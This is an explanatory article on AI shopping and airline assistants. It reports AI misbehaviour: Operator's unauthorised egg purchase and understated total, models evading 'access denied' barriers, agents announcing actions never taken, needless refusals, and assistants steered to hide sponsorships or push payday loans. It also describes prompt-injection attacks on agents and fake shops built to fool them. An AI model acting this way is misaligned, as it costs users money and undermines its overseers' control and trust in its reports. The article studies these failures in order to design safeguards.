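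The researchers then gave every product a score, U, made up of weights for its position, badges, price and so on:

```
probability of choosing product j = exp(U_j) / (sum of exp(U_k) over all eight products)
```

For Claude Sonnet 4, a seller with an "Overall Pick" badge could raise its price by 92% without losing sales. The badge added 1.060 to a product's score, and the weight on the logarithm of the price was −1.623, so a price increase of exp(1.060 / 1.623) − 1, or 92%, would offset the badge's effect.

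| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of selection without a badge | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| With a "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| With an "Overall Pick" badge | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Price rise offset by the "Overall Pick" badge | 92% | 65% | 138% |
| Price rise offset by moving to the top row | about 100% | about 100% | 17% |

Trusting a shop's endorsement can be sensible, since in a real shop it may reflect sales or returns. Paying twice as much for a product because it is in the top row is harder to defend. GPT-4.1 strongly preferred the first column, while Claude Sonnet 4 preferred the middle two. Telling the models to ignore position made little difference, and the bias persisted when they were given a plain text list instead of a screenshot. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's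 preference switched from the bottom row to the top.

Microsoft researchers found a different bias in a simulated market where AI agents represented both the customers and the businesses. In *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), assistants searched for a restaurant or a contractor, asked questions, received offers and paid. The researchers scored each purchase by its utility to the customer:

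```
utility = value × fit − price
```

Value is what the customer would pay to have the whole request met. Fit is 1 if the purchase includes everything the customer required, and 0 otherwise.

Every model strongly favoured the first offer to arrive, accepting it between 60% and 100% of the time. This preference was weakest when GPT-4.1 hired contractors, and even then the model chose the third offer only 13.3% of the time. A business in such a market would gain more from replying quickly than from cutting its prices. Longer lists of search results also left customers worse off. With 100 results instead of three, their total utility fell by 4.3% for GPT-4o and by 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

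Both studies tested GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In Microsoft's search results, the two models chose almost evenly among three identical businesses, whatever the order, but in the mock shop both clearly favoured certain positions. Position bias therefore seems to depend on the interface as well as the model, so an operator has to measure it in its own product.

Shuffling the list for each request would be fair to sellers, because each would get the best position equally often, but the user's purchase would still depend on the order. An operator could instead have the harness collect several offers before showing any to the model, then ask the model to choose twice, with the order reversed the second time. If the two choices differ, the assistant can show the user both products.

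All these models date from 2025 or earlier, but later ones have similar weaknesses. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) tested six leading models from three companies on websites with nudges, which are design features that influence a choice without removing options, and found the models highly susceptible. Extra reasoning changed which nudges worked best but didn't make the models immune. *Nudging Decision Models* (2026) tested three models of a newer type, which choose from a fixed set of options without writing text and so work faster and more cheaply. Nudges swayed these too, especially the kind that works on people without their thinking about it.

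### Operators with something to sell

In the mock shop, a "Sponsored" label made models slightly less likely to choose a product. The result is very different when the operator asks the model to favour a sponsor. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models as assistants on a flight-booking site. The system prompt encouraged each model to favour certain airlines but left the decision to the model. When the user asked for a recommendation, the model had to choose between a cheap flight and a sponsored one at nearly twice the price.

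Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. The models rarely lied about the flights, but they often failed to mention the sponsorship. GPT-5.1 left it out 89% of the time, and Claude 4.5 Opus, which recommended the sponsored flight least often of these four, left it out 98% of the time.

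The models also recommended the sponsored flight more often to users who seemed to have more money, on average to 64.1% of users with well-paid occupations and 48.6% of disadvantaged users. Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the experiments with 12 models and examined this effect more closely in GPT-3.5 Turbo. Raising the site's commission from 1% to 20% hardly changed the recommendations, but raising the user's stated wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased the share of sponsored recommendations from 10–15% to around 90%. Some of this is reasonable, since a rich person loses less by overpaying, but the two flights had comparable schedules, so even a rich user gained nothing by paying more.

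Both teams also tested a more harmful kind of sponsor, payday lenders, which offer short-term loans at very high interest. They told a general assistant to promote these lenders and had a user describe financial distress. GPT-5.1 recommended the loans in 71% of Wu and colleagues' trials. In Maier and colleagues' tests, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o promoted them in all 200 replies, and ten open-weight models did so in 95.8%. Maier and colleagues counted promotions with a program that searched for the lenders' names and phrases such as "payday loan", so it would also have counted a warning against such loans. They read 30 replies and concluded that such warnings were rare, but 30 is a small sample for that conclusion.

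#### What the user can do about it

Maier and colleagues tested whether users could protect themselves by adding a sentence to their request. The most effective sentence asked for a neutral comparison table of all the flights, followed by the cheapest acceptable flight. It reduced sponsored recommendations from 46.9% to 1.0% for the open-weight models and from 53.0% to zero for the two OpenAI models. The starting figure is uncertain, because other LLM judges put it at 65% or 71% for the same replies, but sponsored recommendations fell to nearly zero in every judge's ratings.

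The table credited in the paper's title may have had little to do with the drop. Another sentence, which told the model to pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule and didn't ask for a table, cut the open-weight models' rate to 2.4%. The instruction to choose by price probably caused most of the reduction in both cases, and it only helps users who want the cheapest acceptable product. A third sentence told the model to disregard any instruction to favour sponsors. It cut the rate to 3.7% without mentioning price, so it is a better choice for users with other priorities, such as legroom.

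An instruction from the operator was less effective. When the operator used the system prompt to tell GPT-4o to serve only the customer, the model still recommended the sponsored flight 26% of the time, compared with 45% without that instruction. A more reliable option for operators is to keep information about sponsors out of the model's input.

#### What operators disclose

Advertising in assistants is growing quickly. Maier and colleagues note that OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT in January 2026 and reportedly reached annualised revenue of about $100 million within six weeks. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) reviews official documentation as of May 2026 and finds that companies usually show adverts in clearly labelled sponsored units. ChatGPT may show adverts below its replies to eligible users on the Free and Go plans. Perplexity,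 an AI search company, says that an algorithm ranks its product listings and that advertisers can't pay to appear among related products. The review found no publicly documented system that openly auctions places in the text of a reply.

The flight experiments are therefore closer to what a travel site could do with its own assistant than to what these companies say they do. Steering the advice would take little effort, since one suggestion in the system prompt was enough.

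A commission is harder to notice than a labelled advert below the reply, and it can influence advice even if the operator ranks products fairly. An operator that earns money on each completed purchase has a reason to recommend buying something even when the user would be better off keeping their old machine. Labels on individual products don't reveal this incentive, so the operator would have to state how it earns money from the conversation as a whole.

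#### Effects on real shoppers

In the two experiments in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), participants chose an eBook from a real catalogue using either an AI shopping assistant or a search page. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) reports that, across the 2,012 participants, people selected randomly chosen sponsored books much more often when the assistant actively promoted them than when search results displayed them prominently.

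The participants could also choose between keeping their book and taking $1. If the assistant had talked them into books they didn't want, more of them should have taken the dollar, but there was no significant difference between the groups. This is mildly reassuring, but the sponsored books were chosen at random, so they were probably about as good as the others. The experiment shows that an assistant can change what people buy. Measuring how much they lose as a result would require sponsors whose products are worse or more expensive.

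*Selective Elicitation* examines influence through the assistant's questions. An assistant that asks a traveller about comfort and never about her budget will end up with good reasons to recommend an expensive flight, and each of its statements may be fair. The paper's evidence comes from synthetic shoppers, so it doesn't show how often this influence works on people, but it identifies a weakness in tests that look only at the final recommendation. Assistants should ask more questions than they do now, and operators should check which questions the assistants leave out.

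### Listings that persuade the model

Sellers can influence an assistant without the operator's help. Allouah and colleagues gave a second model a picture of the shop's page and the competitors' market shares, and asked it to rewrite one product's description without inventing features. The new text made no significant difference in three quarters of the combinations of category and buyer, but in the rest the effect was often large. A phone cover gained 23.6 percentage points of market share with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the buyer, and a mousepad gained 21.8 with GPT-4.1. Rewriting costs almost nothing, so a seller can keep trying new descriptions until one works.

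Counting how often a claim leads to a sale understates the differences between claims. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) showed models two products with matching prices, ratings and specifications, and added one sentence to the description of one of them. They raised that product's price in steps of a few percent until the model chose it only half the time. The percentage increase at that point is what the sentence is worth to the seller. They listed the product first in half the trials and second in the other half, so that position wouldn't distort the result.

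When prices were equal, models chose the product with the added sentence at least 95% of the time in six of the conditions, so its effect looked equally strong in all six. But their hidden prices, the markups at which the model became as likely to choose the rival, ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. On $100 headphones, a seller could add up to $1.60 in the weakest condition and $21.40 in the strongest.

A shopper may reasonably pay a little more for headphones that 10,000 other customers chose, if the claim is true. The study also included the sentences "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" and "1 out of 10 buyers returns it". These state the same fact, so the wording is no reason to pay more, yet the favourable version earned one of the largest premiums. An operator could deal with both cases before the model sees the listings, by removing claims it can't verify and stating facts such as return rates in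 the same form for every product.

The main models in the study, including GPT-4o, are old. Buecheler and colleagues also tested Jev, one of the newer models that choose without writing text. Most of the claims did not change its choices, but the strongest ones about popularity did. Models differ so much in which claims affect their choices that sellers will probably write for whichever assistant brings them the most customers.

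### Prompt injection

An injected prompt tries to give the model an order, rather than a reason to choose a product as a persuasive listing does. The attack works because a language model receives the system prompt, the user's message and the web page it has just opened as one sequence of tokens. Markers show where each part begins, but nothing in the software prevents the model from following an instruction in the middle of the page. The model has only learned from examples which parts to treat as instructions, and it sometimes gets this wrong.

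Deleting all instructions from web pages wouldn't work, because legitimate pages are full of them. An airline's help page may ask passengers to enter their booking code and choose a new date, and an assistant that ignored this couldn't rebook a flight. The assistant has to judge which instructions serve the user, and this is the kind of judgment that attackers try to corrupt.

Developers therefore train models to give the system prompt priority over the user, and both priority over text from tools. This helps models resist outsiders such as dishonest sellers, but Maier and colleagues point out that the system prompt's priority also makes an operator's request to favour sponsors effective. A model that followed the ranking perfectly would still obey a dishonest operator.

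Bansal and colleagues tested injections in their simulated market by having one business put false system instructions, or false emergency warnings about its rivals, in its description. They also tried fake awards, invented reviews and scare stories. Against GPT-4o and two small open-weight models, the injections often diverted all payments to the dishonest business. Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most tactics but was somewhat vulnerable to the stronger injection, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was hardly affected by any of them. Yet Sonnet 4.5 was also one of the models that took the first offer every time in some conditions, so resistance to attacks evidently doesn't ensure that a model compares offers.

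#### Why a low success rate can still be dangerous

Suppose an attack has a 1% chance of success each time the assistant reads it. If attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, called the attacker's pass@k, is about 10% after ten attempts, 63% after 100 and 99% after 500. Because one success is enough for the attacker, the operator needs the model to resist every attempt. At that rate, a page that 50,000 assistants read in a day would cause about 500 failures with no further effort from the attacker.

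Real attempts at prompt injection aren't independent. A model that ignores a text once will probably ignore an identical one, so repetition alone may achieve little. But an average success rate of 1% could also mean that one text in 100 works every time and the rest never do. An attacker can buy access to the same public assistant, try variations in private and then use the successful one on every customer. Measurements of prompt injection are therefore most useful when they include how many attempts each attacker had, whether the attacker could adapt the text after a failure, and how the model did in the worst case as well as on average.

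*Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) studies a hard-to-classify attack in which outside content steers an otherwise harmless assistant towards a seller's goal without changing any product facts, adding any permissions or knowing anything about the user. The danger is greatest with proactive assistants, which decide when and how to help. The content can influence the whole conversation after the first recommendation and sometimes the user's final approval. A filter for false claims or forbidden tool calls would find neither. Asking the user to confirm a purchase is also a weaker safeguard if the same assistant has just been persuading her to make it.

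### Fake shops and the banks' warning

A fraudster may not need to influence an assistant's instructions if the assistant is already looking for low prices. *Agentic Commerce*, a description of threats by the payment company Visa, warns of fake shops built to deceive shopping agents. Such a shop looks legitimate, passes automated security checks and offers prices far below the market rate, which would attract an assistant that always picks the cheapest offer. When the assistant pays with the customer's stored card, the criminals collect the payment details.

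On 22 September 2026, a group of banks including NatWest, Bank of America, ING, Capital One, ASB Bank and Commonwealth Bank of Australia jointly warned about the risks of AI shopping agents, according to a Reuters report carried by The Express Tribune (*Int'l banks warn AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks*, 2026). The banks say the technology is advancing faster than industry standards and consumer protections. They are particularly concerned about agents that ask customers for card details and type them into websites, and about agents that steer people towards payment methods with weaker protection. They also say customers don't know whether an AI will act in their interests or whom to turn to if something goes wrong.

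The banks want companies to disclose when an AI agent is involved in a transaction, explain more about how agents make decisions, and protect customers' data. They also want consumers and shops to be free to choose between AI services, and they want those services to work together. Banks have their own interests, since an assistant that controls the checkout can move customers to a rival way of paying, but the concern about card details is still sound. A model can only leak a card number that is in its input, so the harness could withhold the number from the model and pass it straight to the payment system.

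CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* reports that banks have detected personal AI agents inside customers' accounts. An assistant with that access can lose a customer far more than the price of one purchase, which is a reason for spending limits and confirmations that don't depend on the model's judgment.

### When the cheapest product is the wrong one

Consumer Reports, an American nonprofit that tests products, works with Stanford University's Digital Economy Lab on what they call loyal agents. Its *Building Trusted AI Agents for Consumers* sets out three questions: how agents can make secure transactions, what legal duties they should owe their users, and how to make them follow users' preferences. One possible duty is fiduciary, like a lawyer's obligation to put a client's interests first. Consumer Reports' *Reflections from the Conference Board AI Leadership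 Summit* adds four principles, called "loyalty by design". Agents should disclose incentives, manage conflicts of interest, let users take their preferences to another service, and be judged by measurable results for consumers.

The principles sound uncontroversial, so it helps to try them on an awkward case. Suppose a man needs a washing machine for a space 60 cm deep, next to the room where his baby sleeps. A fictional assistant finds three:

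| Price | Depth | Noise | Operator's commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| $380 | 64 cm | loud | none |
| $450 | 58 cm | loud | none |
| $520 | 58 cm | quiet | $40 |

A machine that fits is worth $900 to him. Under the formula from *Magentic Marketplace*, the $380 machine has a utility of −$380 because it doesn't fit. The $450 machine has a utility of $450 and the $520 machine has a utility of $380, so the $450 machine ranks first. But if quiet operation is worth another $150 to him, the $520 machine is worth $530 after its price, and he should buy it. In that case, the recommendation that serves him best is the most expensive machine, which is also the only one that earns the operator a commission.

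The assistant is right to disclose the commission, but the buyer also needs the reason for the recommendation next to the disclosure. He can't judge whether the advice is good from the disclosure alone, and it may put him off the best machine. The assistant could add, for example, that this model costs $70 more than the other one that fits and is much quieter. He can then decide whether the quiet is worth $70, which he knows better than the assistant does.

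Separating the commission from the choice works better than banning recommendations of sponsored products, which would be simpler but would give him the wrong machine in this case. The operator could withhold information about who pays commission while the model ranks the machines, and add the disclosure afterwards. It could also run the same request with the $40 commission moved to a different machine. If the recommendation moves with it, the commission is influencing the advice. Nobody needs to know which machine is best to run this test, so it is practical for products on which sensible people disagree.

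The assistant can only give the right answer if it knows about the baby. Portable preferences would help if he had already told another assistant that he values quiet. Consumer Reports is interested in an open format for storing such preferences, possibly based on a proposed standard called the Human Context Protocol. But the same profile could reveal that he is well off, and in the flight experiments models recommended more expensive options to richer users with no benefit to them. Preferences also go out of date, and quiet may no longer matter to him when the baby is older. It would be safer to share only what a purchase requires, such as "prefers quiet appliances", and to ask him whether it still applies.

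Measuring results for consumers is probably the most useful principle, but also the easiest to get wrong. An operator that measured the average price paid would conclude that the $450 machine was the better result. Merchants also fear that assistants will reduce them to price comparisons, according to NatWest's *agentic payments trust will define the future*. Return rates would reveal the machine that doesn't fit but probably not the loud one, because few people send back a washing machine over noise. It would be better to ask a sample of buyers some weeks later whether they would still choose the same product from the original list.

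A fiduciary duty would require the operator to act for the customer, but a court would still need evidence of what he wanted, and the obvious source is the record of the conversation. If the assistant never asked about noise, the record would show only that he wanted a machine no more than 60 cm deep, and recommending the $450 model would look loyal.

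## Limits on what the assistant may do

An airline can instruct its assistant, in the system prompt, never to refund more than a passenger paid, or it can enforce that limit with a check in other software, such as the harness or the payment system. The model may misread the instruction or lose track of it, or a customer may persuade the model to ignore it. With an enforced limit, if the model submits a $4,200 refund for a $420 ticket, the check blocks the payment regardless of what led the model to submit it.

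Enforced limits can also be wrong, for example if someone enters last year's fare rules, but they repeat the same error every time, so the fault is easier to find.

### The $31 eggs

The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (2025) describes a reporter's test of Operator, an OpenAI product that used a web browser on the user's behalf and was a forerunner of ChatGPT agent. The reporter asked Operator to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered, and logged it in to grocery services that had his credit cards on file. Operator found eggs for $5.99 at a shop with a $20 minimum order, then switched to the delivery service Instacart and, without asking him, bought a dozen for $13.19 plus $18.24 in tip and fees. He found out from an alert on his phone. Operator then reported the total as $19.68 instead of $31.43.

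OpenAI's policy required a confirmation before any purchase, and the company acknowledged that Operator had fallen short of it. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), the safety report published with the product, had already reported that in a test of 607 tasks, the model asked for confirmation 92% of the time when it should have. The safeguard depended on the model recognising that an action needed permission.

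Newer models ask for confirmation more reliably. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that the model asked in 91% of the cases where it should have, and in 100% of those involving financial transactions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports 94% overall and 100% for financial transactions. It also explains that the confirmation policy is text in the system message, so the model receives it as an instruction.

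Even with the written confirmation policy, assistants still make unauthorised transactions in harder tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results with and without the policy on workplace tasks that had ambiguous instructions and easily confused resources. The policy cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4%, and GPT-6 Astra's from 6.8% to 4.3%. OpenAI designed these tasks to cause mistakes, so the rates in ordinary use should be much lower. But an instruction that fails 4.3% of the time in such tests is too unreliable to be the final safeguard on a consumer's credit card.

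### The same policy in the prompt and in code

In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) used the airline tasks of τ²-bench to compare the two kinds of limit. They ran a small open-weight model, gemma-4-26B, with the airline's policy in its prompt. They then added a gate, a program that checks each tool call against rules and blocks any call that breaks them. The gate relies only on tool results and the customer's messages, so the model can't get past it by claiming that the customer agreed.

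With the policy only in the prompt, 234 of the 353 calls that changed something (66.3%) broke the rules. With the gate, 3 of 116 (2.6%) did. Yu and colleagues counted violations with a separate, hand-written set of rules, because judging a gate by its own rules will always make it look good. The 66.3% figure depends on a strict reading of the policy, in which the customer must approve each change separately. If one approval can cover several announced changes, the figure is 36.8%.

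The gate also made the assistant more reliable, raising pass^4 from 21.2% to 34.4%, probably because the model could try something else after a block. However, the airline tasks overstate a gate's benefit because the right action is often to refuse. When Yu and colleagues repeated the test with Llama-3.3-70B, the gated model passed 117 of 250 conversations but made only 28 changes, so it passed at least 89 without changing anything. On the retail tasks, violations fell from 30.8% to 6.9%, but task success didn't improve.

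An operator can also have a second model review each action. In *PolicyGuard* (2026), the reviewing model reads the whole conversation and can tell the assistant which step it missed. This raised pass^4 on the airline tasks by 12 points for GPT-5.4 and 6 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6, so strong models benefit from a check too. A reviewer can judge things that are hard to write as code, such as whether "I suppose so" counts as agreement, but it can also make mistakes. It also adds time, and in Yu and colleagues' own version of it, conversations took 74% longer on average.

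### How the main limits fail

Narrow permissions are the simplest limit. An assistant that can read bookings but not change them can't cancel the wrong flight. Permissions fail when they allow more than the operator or user realised, as when the reporter's login for comparing egg prices also let OpenAI's Operator pay. Users often can't narrow an assistant's permissions. For *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tried out five commercial products and found no way to set permissions for the browser in ChatGPT's agent mode.

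A model may also try to get around a restriction. In another of OpenAI's tests, models met a barrier such as an "access denied" message while working on a task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach the goal by other means in 64% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 19%. OpenAI ran this test without its outer safeguards and mostly with low stakes. An airline that blocks its assistant from issuing refunds therefore achieves little if the assistant can issue travel vouchers of the same value.

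Spending caps limit the size of a loss, whether or not the purchase makes sense. A $20 cap would have stopped the egg purchase, which a $50 cap would have allowed, but only if it applied to the final charge, because the eggs themselves cost $13.19. It is therefore better to enforce a cap through the card or payment system than to rely on the model's reading of a web page. A cap on each purchase also needs a daily limit, or the assistant can make ten small purchases instead of one large one. An operator needs a limit across all its customers as well, since a fault that makes 10,000 people overpay by $50 each costs $500,000 without exceeding a $100 cap on any purchase.

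Rule checks on amounts and eligibility fail when the rules misstate the written policy. Yu and colleagues had a language model turn the policy into rules, and 37% of its proposed airline rules had structural defects that the researchers' software had to repair or reject. The model turned "Authenticate the user before any action" into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was identified, including the two lookup tools that identify customers, so no conversation could have started. Another rule required the customer's approval even to check a flight's status. Rules can also be missing. The retail gate had no rule for refunds to the wrong card or exchanges of an item for itself, which accounted for 21 of the 40 violations that got past it.

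Checks are less reliable when they have to interpret ordinary language. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) tested a gate that matched each request to a step in a work plan. The assistant succeeded in all 64 test episodes with familiar wording, but in only 78% after another model reworded the requests. When a user wrote "the major equipment acquisition" instead of "place the main equipment order", the gate often matched this to the wrong step and blocked work that still needed doing. A gate that checks a booking code or an amount avoids this problem.

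User confirmation fails if the model decides when to ask, as with the eggs, or if the question is too vague. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found products that show "Allow this action?" with no context. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) points out that even an informed approval covers only the effects that the prompt mentions. For example, a passenger who approves "Refund $420" hasn't knowingly agreed to lose her free seat on another flight.

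Delays give people time to notice a mistake. An airline could hold a cancellation for an hour before releasing the seat, but this doesn't help someone whose replacement flight leaves in 40 minutes. Some actions also can't be reversed. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) notes that an issued refund or a cancelled reservation may call for compensation, because the original seat may be gone.

### When to hand off to a person

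A handoff needs a rule for when to make it. Since the confidence that models state is often a poor guide to their failures, an operator may do better to look at what its staff did in similar cases. Pal and Bhattacharya (2026), in *The Stochastic Gap*, propose a rule of this kind, where s is the current situation:

```
hand off if  N(s) < τ   or   H(s) > h₀   or   w(s) > w₀
```

N(s) is the number of past cases in the same situation. H(s) is the entropy of what staff did next, which is 0 if they always did the same thing and 1 if they split evenly between two actions. The score w(s) rises with the amount of money involved. The operator chooses the thresholds τ, h₀ and w₀. An airline's assistant, for example, would hand off a request that is rare, that staff have handled inconsistently or that involves a large sum.

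The thresholds matter a great deal. When Pal and Bhattacharya applied their measures to 251,734 purchasing cases from a multinational company, sorted into 668 kinds of situation, 1.7% of decisions had fewer than 50 precedents, but 12.5% had fewer than 1,000. Precedent also doesn't prove that a decision is correct. If staff have always misapplied a rule about gift cards in the same way, the entropy is 0 and the assistant will repeat their mistake.

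Comparing the costs of handoffs and errors gives a simple threshold for when the assistant should hand a decision to a person. Suppose a decision costs $0.10 if the assistant makes it and $6.10 if a person does, and a wrong refund costs $200 to put right. The handoff is worthwhile if the assistant's chance of error is above 3%, because 3% of $200 is the extra $6. This assumes that the person never makes a mistake. It also leaves out the customer's time in the queue, so an operator that counts only its own costs will get the wrong threshold for its users.

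### The airline refund, with limits

Suppose the passenger whose Friday flight to Denver was cancelled decides to take her $420 back. An airline could combine the limits as follows:

1. **The model proposes.** It writes `propose_refund(booking="K7Q2MX", amount=480)`, having added a $60 seat fee from another trip. This tool can't move money, and it accepts only bookings that belong to the customer who is logged in.

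2. **Code recomputes.** A program checks that the airline cancelled the flight, that she hasn't accepted another seat and that nobody has already refunded the ticket. It works out $420 from the fare record and discards the model's figure.

3. **The passenger sees the exact terms.** The app fills in the screen from the program's result, without using the model's wording. It shows $420, the card that will receive it, and a warning that she gives up the free seat. Her approval covers only these terms, so a different amount or card would need a new one.

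4. **The system pays and keeps a record.** Each approval has a unique number, so the payment system ignores a repeated request. The record contains the model's proposal, the version of the fare rules, the screen she saw, her approval and the payment system's response. The assistant can report success only once that response has arrived.

| Error | What catches it |
|---|---|
| The model proposes the wrong amount | Recomputation |
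| The model picks another customer's booking | Tool permissions |
| The model picks the wrong one of her own bookings | The eligibility check if that flight wasn't cancelled, otherwise only the passenger |
| The harness sends the request twice | The unique number |
| The payment fails but the model announces success | The payment system's response |
| The program contains outdated fare rules | Nothing, until somebody audits the records |
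| The model wrongly tells her she can't get a refund | Nothing, because there is no action to check |
| She takes a refund when she needed the seat | Nothing, unless the warning makes her reconsider |

Checking the payment system's response guards against a failure seen in tests, in which the customer confirms a change and the agent then does nothing. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) calls this phantom execution.

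The last two errors in the table pass every check because the limits apply only to actions, and these errors are in the advice. Yu and colleagues' gate likewise doesn't cover an assistant's statements. The airline can reduce the harm from a false "no" by having the app show both options after every cancellation, regardless of the model's answer.

The unwise refund is harder to prevent. If the passenger takes her $420 and then has to buy a $700 seat with another airline to reach the wedding, she is $280 worse off than if she had accepted the free seat at 6:10, even though the amount is right, she is eligible, and she has read and agreed to the terms. The airline could show the free seat next to the refund on the confirmation screen, but only she knows about the wedding. A program can check that the assistant asked when she needs to arrive, but not whether it understood her answer.

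### What operators do in practice

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on what operators do in practice. Between April and November 2025, the researchers interviewed 20 teams and surveyed practitioners, 86 of whom had a system in production or on trial. These developers' main difficulty was reliability, and they mostly dealt with it by restricting what their systems could do.

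Of the 60 systems for which this was reported, 68% ran at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% ran fewer than five. Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams set out the sequence of tasks in advance, and fourteen used off-the-shelf models and shaped their behaviour through prompts, without further training. One team's agent wrote bug reports for engineers but couldn't touch the live system, while another team's agent had the same access rights as the person using it. Products for outside customers had especially tight restrictions, such as fixed sequences of actions and mandatory human approval at critical steps.

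Pan and colleagues also report that 74% of teams depend mainly on human evaluation. The figure comes from only 31 answers to a question that allowed several choices, and 52% also used a language model as a judge. The teams volunteered, many through the researchers' own networks, and about half of the systems served the company's own employees. The study is therefore better evidence of how cautious developers work than of what a typical shopping assistant does, and practice may have changed since 2025.

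A limit on the number of steps is also a crude safeguard. The airline exchange described at the start takes eight steps, and the passenger gives up her refund at the seventh. Placing the human check just before the action that is hard to undo protects an operator better, however few steps come before it.

### Fatigue, needless handoffs and refusals

Every limit has a drawback for users. For example, people who face too many confirmations stop reading them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of AI agents damaging users' files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the agent's actions were approved automatically, a setting some users turn on to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command without its effect. Since all 290 cases ended badly, they can't show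 how often approval fails. The findings also may not apply to a passenger who sees one confirmation rather than the hundreds a programmer sees.

Reducing the number of approval prompts helps only if the important ones remain. The designs in *Approve What, Exactly?* needed an average of 0.75 prompts per harmless task in simulations. That seems tolerable, but the simulated approvers couldn't get bored as real users can. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns against treating repeated approval as a sign of trust, because users may approve out of habit or fatigue. It suggests showing users whether they can undo an action and reserving stronger warnings for actions they can't undo. Michael and Roesner found that commercial products often leave users with either frequent prompts or an AI reviewer that they can barely inspect or control.

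Refusals can leave people without help. OpenAI made Operator especially cautious before releasing it, and on a standard test it refused needlessly in 45% of cases, compared with 10% for GPT-4o. It was also meant to refuse all banking transactions. That was sensible for a product that skipped one confirmation in twelve, but it gave no help to users who couldn't manage a bank's website on their own.

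A well-built gate seems to block few legitimate actions. Yu and colleagues ran their gate over the conversations recorded without it and compared its refusals with their hand-written rules. All 228 airline refusals and 153 of the 159 retail refusals matched the rules. This shows that the gate applied the policy correctly, but it would still refuse a customer who had a good reason for an exception.

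Needless handoffs are harder to measure because somebody has to judge whether the assistant could have handled the conversation alone. The closest measurement is ChatGPT Health's 64.8% rate of recommending too much care for mild cases. Each such answer can make a patient miss a day's work or pay a doctor's fee, and it takes an appointment from somebody else. An operator that penalises errors but not handoffs may end up with a model that learns to hand off everything. To prevent this, the operator can have staff mark which handed-off conversations needed a person, and track how many users give up while waiting.

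### Introducing an assistant in stages

Operators can find many of these faults with little harm by giving an assistant its powers gradually. Pan and colleagues' interviewees typically released their systems to employees first, since mistakes there did less harm and experts were available to help. Even systems for outside customers usually supported a human expert who made the final decision.

One of the interviewed healthcare teams has an agent that helps clinicians prepare requests for insurance approval. The agent always checks the patient's coverage, then the medical need, then the risks. A language model scores the confidence of each answer. Experts review the answers with low scores and a random sample of those with high scores, which can reveal errors the scoring missed. The team spent months collecting and labelling data before it could test the agent properly. It also learns of some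 mistakes only when a patient's approval is late or somebody loses money. A trial that ends before these consequences appear will make the assistant look safer than it is.

The number of cases matters as much as the length of the trial. If nothing goes wrong in n independent cases, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Google's medical interviewing chatbot had no safety stops in 98 conversations, so the true rate of such stops could still be as high as about 3%. An airline that wants to be equally sure that fewer than one refund in 1,000 is wrong needs about 3,000 correct refunds in a row.

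The airline could first have the assistant propose refunds without issuing them, and compare its proposals with what staff decided. Next, staff could approve each proposal before the airline pays the refund. After that, the assistant could issue refunds under $100 on its own, up to a daily limit, and the airline could raise the cap as correct cases accumulate. Staff who have approved 3,000 good proposals may stop reading them, so the airline should occasionally insert a wrong one to see whether anyone notices.

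OpenAI also released Operator in stages, starting with a preview for a limited group. The egg purchase happened during that preview. It cost one user $31.43 and led OpenAI to promise stricter confirmations. The preview exposed a serious weakness with only a small loss, but a customer with a $200 subscription bore that loss. An airline can avoid this by promising to reimburse passengers for any money they lose through the assistant's mistakes during the trial.

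## Monitoring live conversations

Quality monitoring measures whether an assistant's advice and actions were right, while uptime monitoring measures whether the service responds, how fast, and how often requests end in errors. An assistant that quotes last year's refund rules in two seconds passes every uptime check. An airline that promises to reimburse passengers for its assistant's mistakes therefore won't find those mistakes through uptime monitoring, and it can only reimburse the passengers whose cases it finds.

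Operators can mistake an uptime check for a quality check. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an assistant that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. An LLM judge commented on each test conversation, and an automatic gate decided whether the conversation passed. In one set of 381 conversations, the gate failed 121, every time because the assistant had stopped responding. It passed another 144 in which the assistant responded but the judge noted a quality problem. The gate did not use the judge's comments, so it only checked whether the assistant kept responding.

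### What each signal misses

| Signal | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints | Harm that users noticed and bothered to report | Users who don't know or have given up |
| Ratings | Rudeness, delay, confusion | Wrong advice that pleased the user |
| Repeat contacts | Problems that come back | Users who phone instead, or act on the bad advice |
| Tool errors | Failed searches and payments | Valid calls with the wrong content |
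| Account records | Wrong amounts, duplicates, actions that never happened | Bad advice that led to no action |
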